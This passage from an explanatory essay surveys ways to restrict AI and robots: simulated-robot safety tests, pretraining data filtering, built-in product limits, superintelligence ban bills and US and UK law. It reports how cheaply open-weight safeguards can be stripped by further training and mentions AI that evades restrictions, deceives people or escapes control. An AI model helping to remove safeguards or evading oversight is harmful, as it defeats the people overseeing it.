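A safety check also has to be quick. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated city where pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while the model chooses its next action. The models guided a robot to its destination in 94.4% of runs, but only 0.7% of runs were free of collisions, hazards and traffic violations. On the hardest routes, the robot averaged 3.3 collisions per run when the simulator paused for the model to choose an action, and 40.7 when it did not. About 84% of the collisions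 without pauses happened while the model was still choosing.

Asking the models to reason harder raised the average to 62 collisions. A constitution that a large model consults before every movement could therefore cause accidents, unless a faster system handles obstacles in the meantime. The models in Xu and colleagues' test chose every movement themselves, whereas Google combines its robot models with lower-level systems that prevent collisions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, mentions an evaluation in which real-robot tests ended early because a model's unsafe actions had damaged equipment.

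### Limits in models that anyone can download

People who download open-weight models can often remove their safeguards. Developers add most of these safeguards late in training, by teaching the model not to use dangerous knowledge it already has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the best methods for making a model "unlearn" knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of further training meant to restore it.

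Developers can instead avoid teaching a model dangerous knowledge in the first place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore removed text related to biological threats before pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two words from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

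The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, less than 1% of the training computation. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on tests of knowledge about biological threats and equally well on unrelated subjects. The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, over ten times as much as the older methods could withstand.

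The barrier looks lower when measured in money. O'Brien and colleagues ran this further training in about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. The filtered models still hadn't caught up after that training, so recovering all the knowledge would cost more, and a person would also need the text and some skill. But a determined group could afford many times that amount. The filter also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt.

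Later studies have reported better results but also raised doubts. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and suppressed a subject during pretraining, using medical knowledge as a harmless test case. Restoring that knowledge to a model with a billion weights would take over 20 times as much further training data as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering also works on biological models and that recovery takes more resources in larger ones, but it describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the durability O'Brien and colleagues measured may depend on how the model is represented and not on what it has never learned.

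Leaving things out of the training data has a more basic limitation for robots, because the movements that make them useful can also hurt people. A model can be useful without knowing about biological threats, which are a fairly distinct subject. But a robot that can hand someone a kitchen knife has already learned nearly all the movements it would need to hurt them. Developers could remove demonstrations of weapons, but removing grasping, lifting and pushing would make the robot useless. Filtering therefore suits the general language models that plan a robot's tasks better than the policies that move its joints.

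### Limits that manufacturers have already built in

No country has tried a mandated robot language. The nearest equivalents are limits that manufacturers built into other products because the law required them or officials pressed for them.

| Limit | Where it sits | Who can change it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI's no-fly zones | Flight software and a map | DJI | DJI drones, which are most consumer drones |
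| Remote ID | A radio transmitter in the drone, or an add-on module | The US aviation regulator sets the standard, and makers must resist tampering | Most US drones of 250 grams or more, and lighter ones in commercial use |
| Banknote detection | Copiers and some image software | The makers, with technology from central banks | Most colour copiers and a few major programs |
| EU speed assistance | The car's software, camera and map | The driver, for one trip at a time | All new cars since July 2024 |
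| Gun-blocking 3D printers (proposed) | The printer or the software that prepares its files | The maker or an approved supplier | New printers sold in the state |
| DNA screening | The supplier's ordering system | The supplier | About 80% of commercial gene-synthesis capacity, by the industry's estimate |

The Chinese company DJI began adding no-fly zones to its drones in 2013 and extended them after one of the drones crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015. Near a major airport, a drone would not take off unless the pilot had applied to DJI for permission. Like the location checks proposed for AI chips, this limit relied on the device being able to determine its location.

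On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced the hard block in the United States with a warning that the pilot can dismiss. It had already done the same in Britain and several EU countries, and said it had seen no increase in risk there. DJI argued that the pilot is responsible for a flight, and US law had never required the block. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was substantial evidence that the block had contributed to aviation safety.

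The size of that contribution is hard to establish. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received more than a hundred reports a month of drones near airports while the block was in force, but a pilot who glimpses a drone can't tell who made it or whether it had a block. The change of policy is more informative, because it shows that a limit that depends on a manufacturer's goodwill can end when the manufacturer changes its mind. One company decided to remove the limit and could do so for its whole American fleet without anyone tampering with a drone.

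Remote ID has a firmer legal basis. Since March 2024 the FAA has enforced a rule that most drones must broadcast their identity and position, along with the location of the pilot or the take-off point. The drone can still fly anywhere, but the authorities can find its owner. The broadcasts do little good unless someone is ready to act on them, and in June 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the state, local and tribal police forces it selected knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations.

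The rule also covers home-built machines, which makes it unusually relevant to the SO-101. Instead of meeting the manufacturing standard, hobbyists can attach a separate broadcast module or fly without one at approved sites. This is cheaper than policing every motor and circuit board, but it depends on hobbyists choosing to comply.

**Copiers.** Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes. The machines recognise a pattern that central banks print on the notes. A group of central banks also supplies detection software, which Adobe added to Photoshop in 2003. The European Central Bank counted 18 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in 2024. Detection is only one reason for that low figure, since holograms, special paper and police work also contribute.

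American figures are less reassuring. The Secret Service reported that inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60% of the counterfeit money it recovered in the United States in 2013, up from less than 1% in 1995. Over that period, home printers became much better and cheaper, and people with modest skills took up counterfeiting, which used to require a printing press. The limit may have discouraged many more people, but there is no way to count them.

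Central banks design banknotes, so they can add a mark for copiers to recognise. A robot rule against assault or theft would lack this advantage, because those acts carry no such mark. A factory could label the areas that its robots must not enter, but a general rule against harming people has to work for people who carry no label.

New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from signs or a map and warns the driver or eases off the accelerator. The driver can override it by pressing harder, or switch it off, but it comes back on when the car next starts. Europeans buy 10–11 million new cars a year, about 4% of the roughly 250 million on the road, so even if every manufacturer complies, the rule will take well over a decade to reach most cars.

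When researchers at the University of Leeds lent 79 British drivers cars with a speed limiter they could override, speeding fell, but the people most inclined to speed overrode it most. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked nearly a thousand cars that owners had brought in for servicing. Automatic systems for preventing frontal crashes were on in 93% of the cars that had them, while lane-keeping systems were on in 51%. Lane-keeping systems beep or tug at the wheel on ordinary trips, whereas crash-prevention systems rarely interfere.

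This is probably the best available evidence on how people would treat a robot's safety layer. Most will leave alone a limit they seldom notice, but about half may switch off one that annoys them. The needless restrictions in Cui and colleagues' test are therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

**3D printers.** In March 2025 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, urged the Chinese manufacturer Creality to install software that detects gun parts and refuses to print them. In January 2026 New York's governor proposed requiring this by law, and legislators in Washington State and California introduced similar bills that year. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for such rules, found that police in 20 American cities recovered about 325 printed guns in 2024, up from around 30 in 2020.

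The software has a harder task than a copier, because gun parts carry no standard mark and many resemble ordinary brackets, tubes and springs. Software strict enough to catch them will also block parts for plumbing repairs. The rule would not cover printers that people already own or those that hobbyists build from general-purpose motors and open-source software. Of all the products here, these printers are closest to the SO-101, whose plastic parts are made on a 3D printer.

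Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to do this, estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making DNA. Customers never handle the screening software, so they have no copy to tamper with.

But someone who wants a dangerous sequence needs only one careless supplier. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening programs had missed many dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. After updates, which suppliers could install centrally, the programs caught 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

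### What a mandated robot language could achieve

The laboratory work, including Vanderelst and Winfield's robots and the research on open-weight models, shows that a capable person who wants to remove a built-in limit usually can, although it may take anything from a line of code to weeks of training. The record of cars and drones on sale shows how many people want to. Usually it is a minority, but it can reach half if the limit is irritating, and dangerous users are overrepresented among them.

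An example with invented numbers shows how these findings combine. Suppose a country has 100,000 factory-built robots and 10,000 home-built ones, and requires them all to run a language with built-in limits. If 95% of the commercial owners and half of the hobbyists comply, 100,000 of the 110,000 robots have the limit. If the limit prevents 60% of accidents in those robots, accidents fall by about 55%. But suppose reckless owners are the ones who remove the limit, so that even if no robot had it, their robots would each cause three times as many accidents as the others. The limit then prevents 60,000 of every 130,000 accidents, or about 46%.

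That would be worthwhile for road safety, and it could be for robot safety too. It would do almost nothing to stop a person who wants a robot to injure someone, because that person will be among the 10,000 who don't comply. Home-built robots also make up half of those without the limit in this example, though they are only about a tenth of the total.

The same numbers are a reason to concentrate on factory-built robots, whose manufacturers can also send out improvements. DJI's reversal is a good argument for requiring limits by law, as Vanderelst and Winfield wanted, so that a company can't remove them when they become inconvenient. If a robot relies on a large remote model, the model's provider can apply the limit itself, as DNA suppliers do.

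But the law probably shouldn't prescribe a programming language. The FAA specifies what signal a drone must broadcast and leaves the programming to the manufacturer. A robot rule could similarly require a machine to stop within a certain distance of a person, or never to press with more than a certain force, and let inspectors test the finished product. Such a rule would still apply when builders change languages or replace the trained model.

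A rule modelled on Remote ID would let people experiment freely with home-built robots in a workshop but require a tested stop device before the robots operate among the public. Many hobbyists would probably comply, since a cheap stop device is also in their interest. Police would notice a robot without one more easily on a pavement than in a garage, so the rule would be easiest to enforce where the robot could hurt strangers.

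## Laws, courts and opinion: what has been banned and what a free society allows

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills that would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Neither bill is law, but both are detailed enough to show whom a ban would cover and how officials would enforce it.

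### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. They have described its main definition in two ways. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition in the accompanying press release, which Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the AI to *exceed* human performance across *most* domains. A system would also count if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

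The wording in the press release is narrower, since AI can already match people on a broad range of tasks, but it is still hard to apply without a list of domains. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra can find checkmate in one move but can't get laundry to stay in a washing machine, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give each task.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The trigger for the pause is 10²⁵ training operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers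 would have to submit their plans to the department in advance and get its final approval before releasing a model. The department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, modified or disabled.

Certain company decision-makers could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could "unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly, including people working alone at home. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which Tom's Guide says could include losing their authorisation to operate and forfeiting assets.

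Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes, but pending bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and President Trump could veto a new version. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

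### Does the American bill already cover today's AI?

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that falls short of superintelligence but has a "precursor characteristic", which means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them would be banned. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that this ban would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built.

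Schlangen's best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, wrote that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. The bill requires only that a system can automate *or* greatly accelerate research, so a system that can automate it meets this requirement even if people dispute whether AI has "greatly" accelerated it.

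Casar responds to worries about the bill's breadth by saying it would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reports that he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But he seems to intend the bill's effect on existing systems. In the press release he said it would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. Sanders and Casar also want the new agency to supervise the removal of such capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after changing it.

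This position is coherent, but it makes the bill's title misleading, because the ban on precursors would take effect long before anyone built a superintelligence. The word "possess" is also a problem. Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans among the precursor traits, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so on the broadest reading, a person with an open-weight language model on a laptop would possess a forbidden system. A court might read "deceive" more narrowly, perhaps as misleading the people who supervise the AI. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence could be challenged on that ground.

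Dropping the precursors would create a different problem. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban defined by its worst outcome, such as human extinction, is legally useless because regulators have to act before the harm. It recommends clear thresholds and liability that doesn't depend on intent, and cites nuclear treaties, which ban concrete precursors. The sponsors' approach is therefore reasonable in principle, but their precursors are abilities that testers have to interpret and can't measure as directly as a nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium.

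According to Reason, Casar later said on a November podcast that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, might attract Republican votes. It would leave most chatbots and robot policies alone, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the present bill uses only once and doesn't define.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September 2026. The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence, so a system that played chess badly would still qualify if it could take over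 the army's communications. It's hard to see how anyone could test for that ability safely.

The draft therefore also covers "precursor skills". The Home Secretary would have to list at least four:

- attacking computer systems
- manipulating people
- acquiring money
- developing high-risk technology.

The last of these includes an AI system's ability to design, make, modify or obtain robots that can cause physical harm, with little human direction. A company that deliberately made its model much better at this could be guilty of helping to develop superintelligence, even if the company only wanted to sell engineering software. Automating AI research would also be an offence.

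Under the British draft, individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally order the model's weights destroyed. A person could be convicted for recklessness as well as intent. If someone's work had materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk. Most new frontier models are better at hacking than their predecessors, so Schlangen's objection applies to this draft too.

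But the draft treats owners differently than the American bill does. It forbids developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, and improving the precursor skills, but it has no general offence of possessing a model with those skills. A hobbyist who used last year's open-weight model to steer an SO-101 robot arm would probably not break any rule.

The Home Secretary would enforce the law, mainly through suppliers. Large providers of AI computing would have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing each one used and, where known, for what purpose. Inspectors could enter business premises and test the models there, but could not enter premises used wholly or mainly as a private home. ControlAI apparently accepted this limit on routine inspections even though it considers the technology an extinction risk. The law would also protect whistleblowers and reduce liability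 for people who report their own accidents.

Sobel's bill has little chance of passing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

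### Narrower prohibitions

Legislators have had more success banning particular uses. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited a short list of practices since February 2025. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and using AI to infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

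Under the EU AI Act, a factory in France may buy a humanoid robot with cameras but may not use it to judge whether workers look bored. This rule is easier to enforce because the factory has an address, employees who can complain and revenue from which to pay a fine. The Act largely does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as armed robots on a battlefield.

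A Massachusetts bill first filed in 2023 would ban making, selling or operating a robot or drone with a weapon mounted on it, and using a robot to threaten or harass anyone. It exempts the military and its contractors, and police who use a robot to dispose of a bomb. Police would also generally need a warrant before sending a robot onto private property. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, supported the bill.

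A ban on arming robots is an example of the fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil supported. The owner of an SO-101 could keep the arm, the software and the model, but could not fit a gun to the arm. An armed robot is easier to recognise than a superintelligence because a police officer can see the gun. Police would be too late if the first sign of the robot was an attack, but the ban would let them act against somebody who tested one in a field or offered it for sale.

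Restrictions on military robots have made slower progress. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, under a UN weapons convention. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans those designed to attack people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limits the rest. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But negotiations under the weapons convention require consensus, so one military power can block a treaty that nearly everyone else supports. Autonomous weapons are also hard to distinguish from other weapons. The same software can help a soldier identify a target or fire without the soldier's approval, and an inspector could not tell from the outside which setting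 the owner used.

### The order that switched off two models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled both models late that night. Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

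Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not check its legal basis. However, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter, and Anthropic described its contents in a public statement. 860 AM The Answer's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* quotes the company's complaint that the letter did not specify the national security concerns. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Euronews (2026) reported that the order followed the discovery of weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse.

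In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

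The government took two of the world's most advanced models out of use within hours, without searching any homes. A robot that relied on either model for planning would have lost that ability the same night. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could have stopped only new downloads from the company's site. Officials could also reverse the decision after two weeks of analysis.

The speed had a drawback. The Commerce Department wanted to exclude foreigners but ended up excluding everybody, apparently because a company can't easily tell each user's nationality. American customers lost a service they were allowed to use, under an order they could not read. Control over hosted models makes bans practical, whether or not they are well reasoned.

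### Keeping companies away from open weights

Governments can also restrict open-weight models to some extent. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who has given evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, has pointed out that a state can keep companies from hosting or using these models even if individuals still download them. Banks and hospitals have auditors, insurers and lawyers, and would be unlikely to risk losing their licences by running a banned model. Cloud companies could refuse to run it for their customers, and large download sites could remove it.

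A ban on hosting would matter most for very large models like Kimi K3, which most people can use only on somebody else's servers. People could still download the model for free, but few could run it. The ban would have much less effect on π0, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

Italy's action against the Chinese company DeepSeek shows the reach and limits of such a rule. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could still download them or use a copy on another company's servers. The authority was concerned with personal data, not with suppressing the model. A government trying to suppress it would have to order every host within its borders to remove it and block hosts abroad.

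A hosting ban is therefore a good way to reduce ordinary commercial use, but it is unlikely to stop a determined person with a suitable computer. It could also slow the model's improvement, because fewer companies would pay for better versions they could not use.

### Code as speech

Whether a free society could go further depends partly on its courts. In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech, and courts ruled in two disputes over encryption that it can protect computer code too.

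Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government told him he needed an export licence, and he sued in 1995. Four years later a federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that his source code was speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. The court held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed applicants no appeal to a court. The ruling has been influential, but it is not binding because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before that happened.

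The law professor Peter Junger, who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law, won a more durable ruling in 2000. Another appeals court held that source code is protected speech because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. It added that the government may regulate code more freely than a political pamphlet because code also makes computers do things. A year later, in the DeCSS case, a third court relied on that distinction to uphold the order against posting the DVD-unlocking program. It accepted that the program was speech, but found that the law was aimed at what the program did.

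A court that had to rule on a ban on publishing model weights would probably work through three questions:

1. Are the weights speech? Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read the 52 million numbers in the SO-101's brick-and-bowl policy. That makes the claim weaker than Bernstein's or Junger's, although a lawyer could reply that researchers publish weights to share their results.
2. Is the law aimed at an idea or at a function? If it is aimed at a function, the government needs an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. If it is aimed at an idea, it needs a compelling interest and usually loses.
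3. Must the publisher get permission first? If so, the court would look for clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether model weights are speech. A narrow ban on uploading models that can, for example, help design a biological weapon might well survive a court challenge. A ban on publishing any robot control policy would be much harder to defend, because it would also cover harmless ones, such as a policy for putting a brick in a bowl.

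Research papers would be the hardest to restrict, since they contain ideas in plain language. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict publishing and teaching some AI research. The closest American precedent is from 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. Courts may therefore let the government suppress extremely dangerous technical knowledge for a while, but the case also illustrates the premise that nobody can recall knowledge once it is out.

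### Homes, data centres and searches

One premise of the argument against bans is that catching violators requires surveillance that a free society rejects. American courts have rejected some kinds of surveillance and accepted others, depending heavily on where it is done.

The case closest to training AI models at home is *Kyllo v. United States*. Police suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under hot lamps, so they pointed a thermal camera at his house from the street. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search that required a warrant. Graphics cards also give off heat, so the police would need warrants to scan the homes in a neighbourhood for people training models.

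Electricity records would be another way to look for them. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city was carrying out a search when it recorded each home's power use every fifteen minutes. It found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for evidence of crime. The records would reveal little about a hobbyist. A gaming card uses less power than an electric kettle, so an hour of training could look like an hour of video games. But a cluster of 16 H100 chips would use more than 11 kilowatts day and night, which would stand out in most homes.

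Businesses have less protection. An American safety inspector can get a warrant for a workplace without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that the agency chose it under a neutral inspection plan. For a few "closely regulated" industries, inspectors may not need a warrant at all. The Supreme Court had recognised only four by 2015: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. Data centres are not on the list, but a judge could still authorise regular inspections of the few dozen largest sites. A law could also make consent to inspection a condition of a licence.

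Not every AI ban would require mass inspection of homes, which would be unconstitutional. A ban on large training runs wouldn't need it, but a ban on home training might, unless enforcement relied on tips and online purchases, as drug enforcement often does.

These protections don't give people a right to build whatever they like at home. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress can forbid people to grow marijuana for their own use, because home growing as a whole affects the national market. Similar reasoning would probably let Congress forbid people to train robot policies at home, though the law might catch hardly anyone who broke it.

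### The right to compute

In 2025 Montana passed a "Right to Compute Act," which protects people's ability to own and use computational resources for lawful purposes. State and local governments may restrict that ability only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Courts apply a test close to this one when a government restricts speech because of the ideas it expresses. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar protections.

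In Montana, a state rule requiring a licence for every home graphics card would probably fail this test. A rule against training models that could design biological weapons might pass, since few interests are more compelling than preventing mass death. The phrase "for lawful purposes" also weakens the protection, because the government could argue that a training run it has banned has no lawful purpose.

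Congress can override Montana's law with a valid federal one, and the state's legislators can repeal it. The law is still evidence of what one free society wants to allow. A federal ban that relied on Montana's police would also need the state's cooperation, because Congress can't order state officers to enforce federal law.

### How British law differs

Free societies have quite different legal systems. The United Kingdom protects free expression through its Human Rights Act, but courts there can't strike down an act of Parliament. If they declare an act incompatible with human rights, it stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. If Parliament passed Sobel's bill, AI companies could challenge particular decisions by the Home Secretary, but courts could not annul the ban.

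British law also goes further in punishing possession of information. A person who holds material likely to be useful to a terrorist, without a reasonable excuse, can go to prison for up to 15 years. Police with the proper authority can demand the key to an encrypted file, and refusing is a crime. In February 2025 the government introduced a bill that would make it an offence to possess an AI model made to generate images of child sexual abuse. The bill would in effect ban possessing certain model weights, yet it caused little of the constitutional argument that a similar federal law might provoke in the United States.

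A British ban on some robot policies would therefore be legally easier than an American one. The police would still have to find the files, and ControlAI's draft would not let its inspectors enter people's homes.

### Which restrictions American law would probably allow

The constitution is a much smaller obstacle to rules for companies than to rules for private individuals.

| Restriction | Likely result in US courts | Main reason |
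|---|---|---|
| Selling finished robots without approval | Allowed | Congress already regulates cars, drugs and aircraft this way |
| Running a large training site without a licence | Allowed | It is a business activity, and inspectors can get warrants |
| Hosting or commercially using certain models | Mostly allowed | The rule is aimed at a service, though hosts might claim a right to speak |
| Publishing model weights | Uncertain | Weights may be speech, and a permit system would be a prior restraint |
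| Publishing or teaching research | Mostly struck down | The rule is aimed at ideas |
| Training or keeping a model at home | Possibly valid, but hard to enforce | Police usually need a warrant and a reason to suspect someone |

These are predictions, and courts tend to defer more to the government when it can show an immediate danger. The pattern is still fairly encouraging for supporters of a narrow ban, because the restrictions in the top half of the table affect the activities that depend most on scarce chips and large companies.

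Sanders has also proposed restricting only large facilities. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium would be easy to enforce, but it would block data centres for hospitals and online shops as well as those for training AI, and it would leave existing ones running.

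### What polls measure

Americans are worried enough about AI to support restrictions. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result measures support for a ban, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want better testing or higher taxes on it instead.

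Polls on a ban itself also find majority support. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar, who was promoting his bill, cites a survey by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it. He does not give the wording or the sample size. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in Britain, conducted for ControlAI, 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

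The answers a poll offers can change what a majority means. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Those are different policies, and a person who wants proof of safety first might support a licence but oppose Sanders and Casar's permanent ban. In surveys of this size, chance alone moves a result by only two or three percentage points, so the wording is a bigger concern than the number of people surveyed.

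None of these questions mentioned how a government would enforce the ban. Most respondents have probably never trained a model, and may assume the ban would affect only a few rich companies. They give up nothing by supporting it. Their answers might change if they had to register a graphics card, wait longer for a new medicine or let an inspector look through their computer.

Americans' views on privacy suggest that many would object. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,100 US adults, 71% were very or somewhat concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them. If 70% of adults support a ban and 71% have that concern, at least 41% hold both views, because the two groups add up to 141%. The surveys are three years apart, and a person can be concerned about data collection and still accept it for a good reason. But the overlap is large enough that support for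 a ban could fall sharply once Congress proposed to monitor home computers.

Votes on data centres are better evidence of what people will accept, since they have real consequences. Landes reports that about 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure rather than superintelligence. Still, they were willing to restrict large facilities near their homes, which is the kind of restriction that intrudes least on private life.

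Pollsters could test how enforcement affects support for a ban on superintelligence by splitting a sample at random. They could ask one half about the ban alone and the other half about the same ban with a specified method of enforcement, such as licences for data centres or inspections of home computers, and then compare the levels of support.
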